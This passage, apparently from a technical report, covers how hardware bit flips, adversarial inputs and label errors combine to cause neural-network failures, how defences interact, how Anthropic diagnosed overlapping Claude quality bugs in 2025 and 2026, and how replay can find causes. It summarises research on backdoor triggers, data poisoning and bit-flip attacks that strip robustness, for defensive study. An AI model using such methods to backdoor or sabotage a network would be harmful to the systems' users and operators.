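Error-correcting memory works well when bit flips are rare, but some operators lower a chip's memory voltage to save energy, which makes flips common. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that if 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors, more than common codes can correct. A network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights would have about 93,000 such words.

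An error-correcting code can protect against both accidental and deliberate bit flips, because it works the same way whatever caused the flip. *DeepNcode* (2024) applies Hamming codes, a standard family of these codes, to networks with 4-bit and 8-bit weights and reports high detection rates for both kinds of flip. But like a checksum calculated after training, a code also preserves any backdoor already in the weights.

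Checksums can detect wrong arithmetic without repeating all of it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (3, 4), and receives the inputs 5 and 6. The neurons should output 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Multiplying the inputs by the column sums of the weights, 4 and 6, gives the same total, since 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault changes the 39 to 47, the outputs add up to 64, which doesn't match the 56 from the column sums. According to Liu and colleagues, checking both rows and columns can also correct a single error.

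The checksum detects a corrupted weight only if the software calculated the column sums before the corruption. If the weight of 4 becomes 8, the outputs add up to 80, while column sums stored from the original weights still give 56. Column sums calculated after the change also give 80, so the check misses the error. An adversarial input passes the check in either case. If an attacker changes the 6 to 6.5 with the original weights in place, the output total and the check both become 59, because the hardware has processed the altered input correctly.

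Repeating the calculation has the same weakness, and it also misses permanent faults if the same circuit does the work twice. The faulty core at Facebook would have produced the same wrong result both times. Liu and colleagues describe an accelerator that avoids this problem by using a separate unit to recalculate everything assigned to its known faulty parts.

### Limits on activation values

An activation is a neuron's output. Some bit flips produce activations far larger than any in normal use, so software can record each layer's normal range and correct any value outside it.

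Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived such activation limits from about 143,000 ImageNet training pictures. They then flipped sign and exponent bits, one at a time. In ResNet-50, 1.8% of the flips in weights changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Nearly all of these flips produced an out-of-range activation. When all activations stayed within their limits, the answer changed in about 5 cases in 100,000.

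After detecting an abnormal value, the software can reduce it to the limit or set it to zero. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) uses zero and reports a 68.92% improvement over an unprotected VGG-16 network classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, at a fault rate of one in 100,000. Activation limits need no retraining, but they can't repair infinite or invalid numbers this way. For those, Geissler and colleagues assume that another system takes over or that there is time to repeat the calculation.

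These experiments tested the limits against bit flips, but an adversarial input may never exceed them. The attack on the four-input classifier, for example, lowered each signal from 0.3 to 0.2, which is well within a normal range. Limits could interfere with a Rowhammer backdoor whose trigger raises a neuron's signal from 0.1 to 10, but an attacker who knew the limit could design a trigger that stays below it. None of the studies discussed here tested either possibility.

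Data errors can also weaken the limits. If one corrupted picture produces an activation of 500 while the team is recording the normal range, a limit that should have been 20 becomes 500. A hardware fault that produces an activation of 400 then goes unnoticed. If the range is too narrow, the software will suppress valid signals from unusual pictures. Geissler and colleagues checked that their limits never took effect when they ran test pictures without faults. A team should repeat that check on pictures with glare, fog and rare categories.

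### Training with simulated bit errors

Stutz and colleagues combined two training methods. The first, weight clipping, keeps every weight within a narrow range. The network must then rely on many weights to reach a confident answer, so losing a few matters less. The second method simulates bit errors. Each training step runs the examples once with the correct weights and once with random bits in them flipped, then uses both results to update the correct weights.

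With 1% of its weight bits flipped, a network without either method misclassified 32.05% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 4.32% without flips. Using both methods reduced the error with flips to 6.36%, and the error without flips was 4.62%. How the software rounded the weights also mattered. In a 4-bit network with clipping and 0.05% of bits wrong, rounding to the nearest value instead of always rounding down reduced the error from 90.40% to 5.75%. Without bit errors, the difference was only half a percentage point, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed it.

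#### From random flips to chosen ones

Training against random flips also helped against an attacker who chose the flips. The table gives the highest error rate, in per cent, that any of the attacks achieved on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or bit errors | 4.89 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 91.18 |
| Clipping | 5.34 | 20.48 | 60.76 | 83.93 |
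| Clipping and random bit errors | 5.42 | 14.66 | 33.86 | 80.36 |
| Clipping and chosen bit errors | 5.54 | 15.20 | 26.22 | 77.43 |

Here one measure clearly helps against both accidental and deliberate faults. Stutz and colleagues note that random noise in training pictures generally does not protect against adversarial inputs. They attribute the better result here to the large number of simulated errors, about 880,000 per step, when the attacker makes at most 640. But with 640 flips, every network failed on most pictures. On TinyImageNet, adding random bit errors to clipping raised the error rate without flips from 37.42% to 42.30%, and the network did slightly worse against 80 flips chosen by the attacker than it did with clipping alone.

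These attacks tried to raise the overall error rate, so the results do not show that this training would stop a one-flip backdoor.

#### Errors elsewhere in the chip

Inputs and activations may be stored in the same low-voltage memory as the weights. The next table gives CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent when random flips affect each of these:

| Training | No bit errors | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
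|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate clipping | 4.96 | 7.04 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
| Tight clipping | 5.62 | 6.65 | 26.50 | 27.36 |
| Moderate clipping, errors in weights | 4.62 | 6.36 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| Moderate clipping, errors in weights and inputs | 5.50 | 7.49 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| Moderate clipping, errors in all three | 9.16 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

Tight clipping made the network more tolerant of errors in its weights but less tolerant of errors in its inputs and activations. A team that tested only weight errors would have chosen tight clipping over moderate clipping. Training with input errors reduced the damage from input errors by more than half but increased the damage from activation errors. The network trained with all three kinds of error was the most evenly protected, but had nearly twice the error rate on a chip without faults.

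Simulated faults also have to vary during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit flips, its error was 7.41% on that pattern and 61.59% on random patterns with the same number of flips. The network had learned to work around one chip's faults and would probably have failed on another chip.

#### A training setting that cancels the benefit

Label smoothing is a common way to make a network less overconfident. Instead of treating the correct class as certain, Stutz and colleagues gave it a target of 90% and divided the other 10% among the nine wrong classes. The four cells, as error rates in per cent for networks with weight clipping, are:

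| | No bit errors | 1% of weight bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 4.42 | 13.08 |
| Smoothed labels | 4.67 | 29.40 |

The interaction I is 29.40 + 4.42 − 13.08 − 4.67 = 16.07 percentage points. Clipping spreads the evidence over many weights because training pushes the model towards high confidence. Smoothing removes that pressure, though it barely affects ordinary accuracy.

Randomly changing 10% of the labels has the same effect on average as this smoothing, and Stutz and colleagues report that experiments with label noise confirmed their explanation. Wrong labels in training may therefore make a network less tolerant of hardware faults. Cleaning the labels might improve that tolerance, although none of the studies discussed here measured this directly. People's labelling mistakes are less random than this noise, so their effect could be smaller.

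### Adversarial training, backdoors and bit flips

Researchers have not settled whether adversarial training lowers tolerance of accidental hardware faults. Liu and colleagues expect defences against altered inputs to help only partly with hardware faults, because an attack on the input leaves the weights intact, while a hardware fault can corrupt weights, activations or arithmetic. Conversely, Galloway and colleagues point out that networks with some natural tolerance of internal faults can still fail on adversarial inputs.

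The evidence on deliberate memory faults is better. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) reports an attack on networks adversarially trained with TRADES. Flipping between 30 and 101 chosen bits reduced their robustness to adversarial inputs by 59.9% to 72.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 1%. If the robustness figures are percentage points of accuracy under attack, I is at least 58.9. The protection from adversarial training is stored in the weights, so an attacker who can change them can remove it without a noticeable loss of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training therefore needs error-correcting memory or a weight-integrity check alongside it.

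Adversarial training can also affect a network's vulnerability to backdoors from poisoned data. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making networks more robust to adversarial inputs made them more vulnerable to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of this trade-off and describes their general finding similarly.

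Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training on backdoor attacks depends on the alterations used in training. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with several kinds of trigger and trained ResNet-18 networks on it. In the table, "pixel changes" alter brightness or colour, and "spatial changes" move pixels slightly.

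| Trigger | Adversarial training | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | Trigger success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | None | 94.82 | 100 |
| Small patch | Pixel changes up to 12/255 | About 80 | 100 |
| Small patch | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | About 70 | Near 0 |
| Small patch | Spatial changes | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Faint image over the whole picture | None | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Faint image over the whole picture | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 87.17 | 4.56 |

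Spatial changes distort a small patch, so the network doesn't learn to rely on it, but they worked poorly against the faint image. Training with both kinds of change reduced the average trigger success rate across seven backdoors from 97.24% to 2.44%. These comparisons measured only accuracy on clean pictures and trigger success, not resistance to adversarial inputs, which is the usual goal of adversarial training.

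The type of poisoning probably matters too. NeurIPS's review summary (2020) of Weng and colleagues' paper suggests that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, and so learn triggers that always appear with the same correct label. Gao and colleagues used this kind of poisoning, with correct labels, for the small patch in the table. The trade-off may therefore be much weaker for backdoors that rely on wrong labels.

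### Filtering inputs and cleaning labels

Input filters are meant to remove alterations before the network receives the picture. Suppose five pixels in a row each have a value of 0.3, and a dead camera pixel or an attacker changes the middle one to 0.9. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of itself and its two neighbours restores the 0.3. The same filter does nothing against an attack that raises all five by 0.1, and it may erase a thin line that distinguishes one road sign from another.

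Shafique and colleagues note that most adversarial attacks ignore this filtering stage. A filter, like imprecise hardware, may therefore look effective only because the attacker did not prepare for it. It also cannot protect against a hardware fault that corrupts the picture after filtering. None of the studies discussed here tested an input filter on faulty hardware.

Label cleaning involves a different compromise, between removing mislabeled examples and keeping correctly labeled ones. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) trains several classifiers and compares their predictions with the recorded labels. A majority filter removes an example when most of the classifiers predict a different label, while a consensus filter removes it only when all of them do.

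Suppose 500 of 10,000 pictures have wrong labels. Each of three classifiers wrongly disputes 10% of the correct labels and misses 20% of the wrong ones, independently. The results would be:

| Filter | Correct examples removed | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 266 | 52 |
| Consensus | About 10 | 244 |

A consensus filter is safer when data are scarce, and a majority filter is better when wrong labels are the greater danger. But if all three classifiers dispute the correct label of a rare road sign, both filters discard the example, because voting can't correct an error that all three share, just as it can't correct a fault that affects all three redundant copies.

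### Repeating the combined test

After adding a protection, the tester should repeat the whole four-cell test, not just the test that the protection was meant to pass. In this invented example for the delivery vans, the numbers are accuracies in per cent and I is in percentage points:

| | Neither | Fault alone | Attack alone | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 95 | 88 | 70 | 60 | 3 |
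| Protection A | 92 | 75 | 82 | 52 | 13 |
| Protection B | 94 | 92 | 74 | 70 | 2 |

A security team that tested only the attack would choose A, which raises accuracy by 12 points. When the fault is also present, A lowers the vans' accuracy by 8 points compared with no protection, while B raises it by 10. The tester should also adapt the attack to each protection, for example by designing a picture that passes the filter, keeps activations within their limits or fools most of the models in an ensemble.

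*RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) assigns a network's layers to different chips according to how sensitive each layer is to faults. This raised accuracy under transient faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points, but the study excludes adversarial inputs and permanent faults, so an operator who expects either would have to test the arrangement again.

Costs also differ in kind, so a single figure for "overhead" can mislead:

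| Protection | Reported or expected cost |
|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory on an NVIDIA A6000 (Lin and colleagues) | 6.5% of memory; programs run 3% to 10% slower |
| Three full copies | About three times the computation and energy, plus the voter |
| Activation limits (Geissler and colleagues) | Extra comparisons in the protected layers; no retraining |
| Simulated bit errors, 8-bit weights (Stutz and colleagues) | Two passes per training step; less than 0.8 points of accuracy; lower voltage saves about 20% of energy |
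| Simulated bit errors, 4-bit weights (Stutz and colleagues) | Two passes per training step; less than 2 points of accuracy; lower voltage saves about 30% of energy |
| Adversarial training with pixel and spatial changes (Gao and colleagues) | 12.8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on CIFAR-100 |
| Fault-aware placement of layers (Debnath and colleagues) | 2.38% more delay and 3.34% more energy |

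The energy savings depend on low voltage causing errors only in the weights. If 0.1% of the input bits were also wrong, the error rate of the 8-bit network trained with errors in its weights would rise from 4.62% to 11.3%. Keeping inputs in a separate memory at normal voltage would avoid this but complicate the chip.

A small loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh a large gain under rare conditions. The vans classify a billion pictures a day, so B's one-point drop in accuracy means about 10 million more wrong answers a day. If one van in 1,000 has a permanent fault and attackers alter 100,000 pictures a day, B would prevent about 40,000 failures a day from the fault alone, 4,000 from the attack alone and 10 from the combination. B is worthwhile only if the failures it prevents are, on average, more than 200 times as harmful as the mistakes it adds. Replacing the faulty computers would prevent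 the hardware failures without lowering accuracy on the other vans, so the company should consider that first.

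## Finding the causes when failures overlap in operation

An operator has to find out which computer is faulty before replacing it. In a laboratory, the tester knows where the fault is because they injected it, but an operator sees only wrong answers and has to work back from them to the causes.

Overlapping faults are harder to diagnose because their symptoms mix. A van that misreads stop signs may have a flipped bit in its weights, an altered sign in view or a network trained on wrong labels. Fixing one fault can also hide another. Suppose reloading the weights removes a flipped bit, and the van then reads even an altered sign correctly. The operator closes the case, although the altered sign is still there. A fault that affects only a few machines or requests may barely change the service's average quality.

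### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

All these difficulties appear in Anthropic's unusually detailed *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Bug | Models | Began | Fix or rollback | Published extent |
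|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | None |
| Error in choosing the next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | None |

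The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers. Two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in a single hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

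The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error.

#### How a workaround hid the third bug

The third bug had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one at random from the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround.

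The cause was a mismatch in precision between steps that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the highest probability as 0.4010 and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability, the most probable token fails the test because its rounded value is too low.

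In August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

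Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround at the same time, a day or less after the second bug had begun to affect the same TPU service. Diagnosis would have been easier if it had corrected the mismatch first and removed the workaround in a later release, because any new errors would then have started with the removal.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic gives several reasons why the bugs were hard to diagnose. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a problem. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together the bugs looked like random degradation. When complaints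 jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Average accuracy would have revealed little about the misrouting. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose that Claude normally gets 90% of test questions right and only 70% on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points. That is too small for a 1,000-question test to detect reliably, since its standard error is about 0.95 points. Comparing the servers with each other is far more sensitive, because accuracy in a sample of 200 misrouted requests would be 20 points lower, with a standard error of about 3 points.

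Anthropic's first explanation was also too simple. In an early notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, the company blamed a faulty software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1. It did not add Opus 3 to the list of affected models until 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

The engineers separated the bugs mainly by matching symptoms to specific changes and rolling those changes back, helped by specific examples from users. For the third bug, they wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there anyway. This was a sensible precaution for users, but it leaves open whether the bug ever affected that model.

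Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, despite a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service. Evaluating the live service addresses the routing bug most directly, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that requests are going to other servers.

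#### Overlap without evidence of amplification

The three bugs were faults in software and configuration, not hardware faults, adversarial inputs or data errors, although the third looked like silent data corruption from the outside. The case shows how hard overlapping faults are to diagnose, but it is not a compound failure in the sense used here.

It does not show amplification between the bugs either. All three may have affected Sonnet 4 in the same week, so some requests could have been affected by two of them. Anthropic does not report any such request or measure quality under each bug alone in its report, so nobody outside the company can calculate I.

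However, two smaller interactions are visible. The workaround cancelled the effect of the approximate method's bug, and the load-balancing change amplified the routing error. If that change would have been harmless without the routing error, their interaction added about 15 percentage points to the share of requests affected in the worst hour (16% minus the original 0.8%). This figure doesn't measure how bad the answers were. Load balancing affected how much the fault mattered, as the driving situation does for a faulty car.

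### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three product changes:

- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. They reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, they changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. They fixed this on 10 April.
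- On 16 April, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at programming. They removed it on 20 April.

Only the first two changes overlapped in time, but users had seven weeks of varying trouble and could not tell that the cause had changed. The deletion bug also had two seemingly unrelated symptoms. Besides making Claude forgetful, it prevented the software from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

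Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When engineers replay a failure on a machine that differs from the user's in some forgotten setting, they can wrongly rule out the component that caused it.

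To find the harmful instruction, engineers removed lines from Claude's standing instructions and measured the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic writes that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, but it published no separate results for the line and the other changes. Removing one line at a time also fails to find the cause when either of two lines is enough to produce the problem, because the problem remains after just one is removed.

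### When repair records mislead

A related difficulty in hardware diagnosis is that a single fault can produce several symptoms. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to decide which of a broken machine's more than 100 replaceable parts to repair. An older system used hundreds of hand-written rules, which worked well for single symptoms. If a machine had both memory errors and a slow PCIe connection (the link between its processors and other parts), the rules called for repairs to both. Often only the memory was faulty, and modules with reduced capacity were slowing the connection. Technicians following the rules therefore replaced good parts or repaired the wrong one first.

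HardwareDx is a neural network that accounts for how the parts connect. If two GPUs on the same PCIe chain go missing, it identifies the chain as the likely cause. If they are on different chains, it points to the GPUs or the board behind them. In a randomised trial, average repair time was shorter with HardwareDx than with the rules, by 16.1% on a TPU platform (standard error 2.6 points) and by 18.3% on machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs (standard error 7.6 points). These figures cover hardware faults only.

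Old repair records are a poor guide to causes, especially when two parts fail together. Two invented cases show why:

| Parts actually faulty | Repairs | Test results | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and cable | Memory first, then cable | Fail, then pass | Only the cable was faulty |
| Memory only | Memory and cable together | Pass | Both were faulty |

Wen and colleagues acknowledge two problems with how their model learns from past repairs. It treats every step before the last as a failure, which can penalise a repair that was necessary but not sufficient, and it gives equal credit to all repairs made at the same time. In the trial, the system instead relied on its predictions of which parts were faulty, learned from experts' labels. Those labels also contain mistakes, because the experts have to infer the cause from the same case histories.

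### Labelling data as faulty or attacked

An automatic monitor could sort failures by cause as they happen. In *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026) built one for networks split between a small device and a server. The device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate signals to the server, which runs the rest. A small classifier on the server examines these signals and labels them clean, faulty or attacked. The distinction matters because a hardware fault calls for a self-test or maintenance, while an attack calls for rejecting the input or treating it with caution.

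The researchers used a ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet pictures. They collected clean signals, signals from simulated hardware faults and signals from altered pictures, then balanced the three groups. The simulated faults imitated how errors spread through matrix multiplication on a GPU, and corrupted between 0.4% and 10% of the values in a layer. The attacker knew the device's half of the network but could only query the server's half.

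They also varied how strongly the device compressed the signals, and they recommend sending three channels (three grids of numbers per picture). This setting gave the classifier an F1-score of 97.84% and added 31.07% to the number of operations. The F1-score falls both when the classifier misses cases and when it raises false alarms. One channel gave 90.04% with 26.59% more operations, and twelve gave 98.65% with 34.52% more.

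The scores warrant caution for two reasons. The detailed results for three channels imply an F1-score nearer 96.8% if the classes are equal in size. The values in the faulty signals also varied much less than those in the clean ones (standard deviation 0.11, against 0.70). If scaling each group separately caused this difference, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the scaling.

The larger problem in operation is that attacks are rare. The three-channel classifier labelled 4.42% of clean signals as attacked. If the delivery vans used it on their billion pictures a day, it would catch about 98,000 of the 100,000 altered pictures but raise about 44 million false alarms, so only one "attacked" label in 450 would be right. The classifier never labelled a clean signal as faulty, but the test had only about 250 clean signals, so the true rate of that error could still be as high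 as 1.2%.

Esposito and colleagues do not describe any sample with both a hardware fault and an attack. Each training example has one cause, and the classifier has to choose one label, so it will miss one of the causes when a signal has both. If it chooses "faulty", the operator repairs the device and the attacker can try again. If it chooses "attacked", the operator rejects the picture and the defective device stays in use. The classifier may well choose "faulty", because the attack is built to change the picture only slightly, but nobody has tested this.

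A better design would have separate outputs for a fault and an attack, so that both could be positive. The researchers could train it by injecting their simulated faults while the device processes altered pictures.

### Dividing the blame

Automatic diagnosis has a general weakness of picking a single cause. *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in groups of cooperating AI agents, looks for one "decisive error" even when several errors jointly caused the failure. The decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In the San Francisco taxi accident, correcting either the map or the judgment about the impact would have prevented the dragging. The two errors tie under this definition, and an investigator who named only one would leave the other in place.

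*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns an agent's work with one step changed and measures how the outcomes shift. For steps that interact, it estimates Shapley values, which divide the harm by averaging each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Suppose fault A alone does 3 units of harm, fault B alone does 1, and both together do 10. The interaction accounts for the remaining 6. A contributes 3 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6, and B's share is 4. Each fault receives its own harm plus half of the interaction. The shares add up to the total harm, but they don't show that most of it needed both faults, so an investigator should also report the interaction. The method was validated only on synthetic cases.

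In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested repairs in combination on a system that captioned pictures in three stages. The first stage detected objects and activities, the second composed possible captions and the third chose the best. The researchers paid people online to correct each stage's output, fed the corrections back into the system and asked other people to judge the resulting captions.

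| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detection | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Composition | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Choice | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

Correcting the final choice helped more than correcting detection, which the designers had expected to matter most. Some corrections made captions worse. For example, the first stage wrongly detected a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the word "computer", the second stage rated a bear in glasses as too unlikely and described a person instead.

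Nushi and colleagues emphasise how entangled the stages were. On average, however, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. With 1,000 pictures, the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance. Corrections may have helped each other on some pictures and clashed on others, with the effects cancelling out in the average. An investigator who wants to explain a particular failure therefore has to replay it.

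### A replay procedure

Replay after a jump in the training loss changes the machines and the checkpoint. In a deployed system, the investigator changes the machine and the input:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Before anyone restarts or reloads the machine, save the exact input, the model version and the machine's identity. Copy the weights from working memory, since the file on disk may be intact. Save the settings, the random-number state and the size of the batch too.
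2. **Repeat the failure** on the same machine with nothing changed.
3. **Replay the original input on known-good hardware** with the same model and software.
4. **Replay a clean input on the suspect machine.** For a road sign, this could be a photograph of the same sign without the alteration, in similar light.
5. **Run the clean input on the known-good machine**, which completes the four-cell test.

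If the failure recurs in step 2, the other three results point to an explanation:

| Original input, good machine | Clean input, suspect machine | Clean input, good machine | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The machine and the input cause the failure together |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The input is enough |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The machine is enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Either is enough |
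| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The machines share a fault, for example in the model or software |

The known-good machine should at first be the same type as the suspect one. Anthropic's third bug gave wrong results on TPUs and right ones on ordinary processors, which could look like a broken chip, but a second TPU running the same software could have shown the same error. If the failure seems to depend only on the input, wrong training labels may still have made the network vulnerable to that input. Replaying the input on a network trained with cleaned labels tests this.

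A replay is useful only if it reproduces the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated task at 24 points and restored several copies from each. The task used software tools that failed at random, and a fixed script chose the actions. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. An investigator should compare a replay with the record of the original failure, not just with another replay.

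If one replay in step 2 does not reproduce the failure, the cause may still have been a transient fault, an intermittent fault or a condition that nobody saved. Extra monitoring can also make a fault disappear, as it did on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs, so it helps to run some replays with the monitoring off.

When several changes are suspect, the investigator should test them one at a time, starting each test from the same saved state. If users can't wait for this, an operator can first roll back every recent change to restore the service, then reintroduce the changes separately on a test machine and replay the saved requests. If no single change reproduces the failure, the investigator should test them in pairs. If removing each change alone doesn't stop the failure, two of them may each be sufficient to cause it, and the investigator has to remove both.

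Suppose a van has misread an altered stop sign, and the replays match the first row of the table. This one picture proves that the flipped bit and the altered sign can cause a failure together. To find out how often they do, the tester copies the faulty weights to a test machine, runs a few hundred clean and altered pictures through both the faulty and the sound networks, and calculates I. If the flipped bit matters for many altered signs, the company should check the other vans' weights before it closes the investigation.
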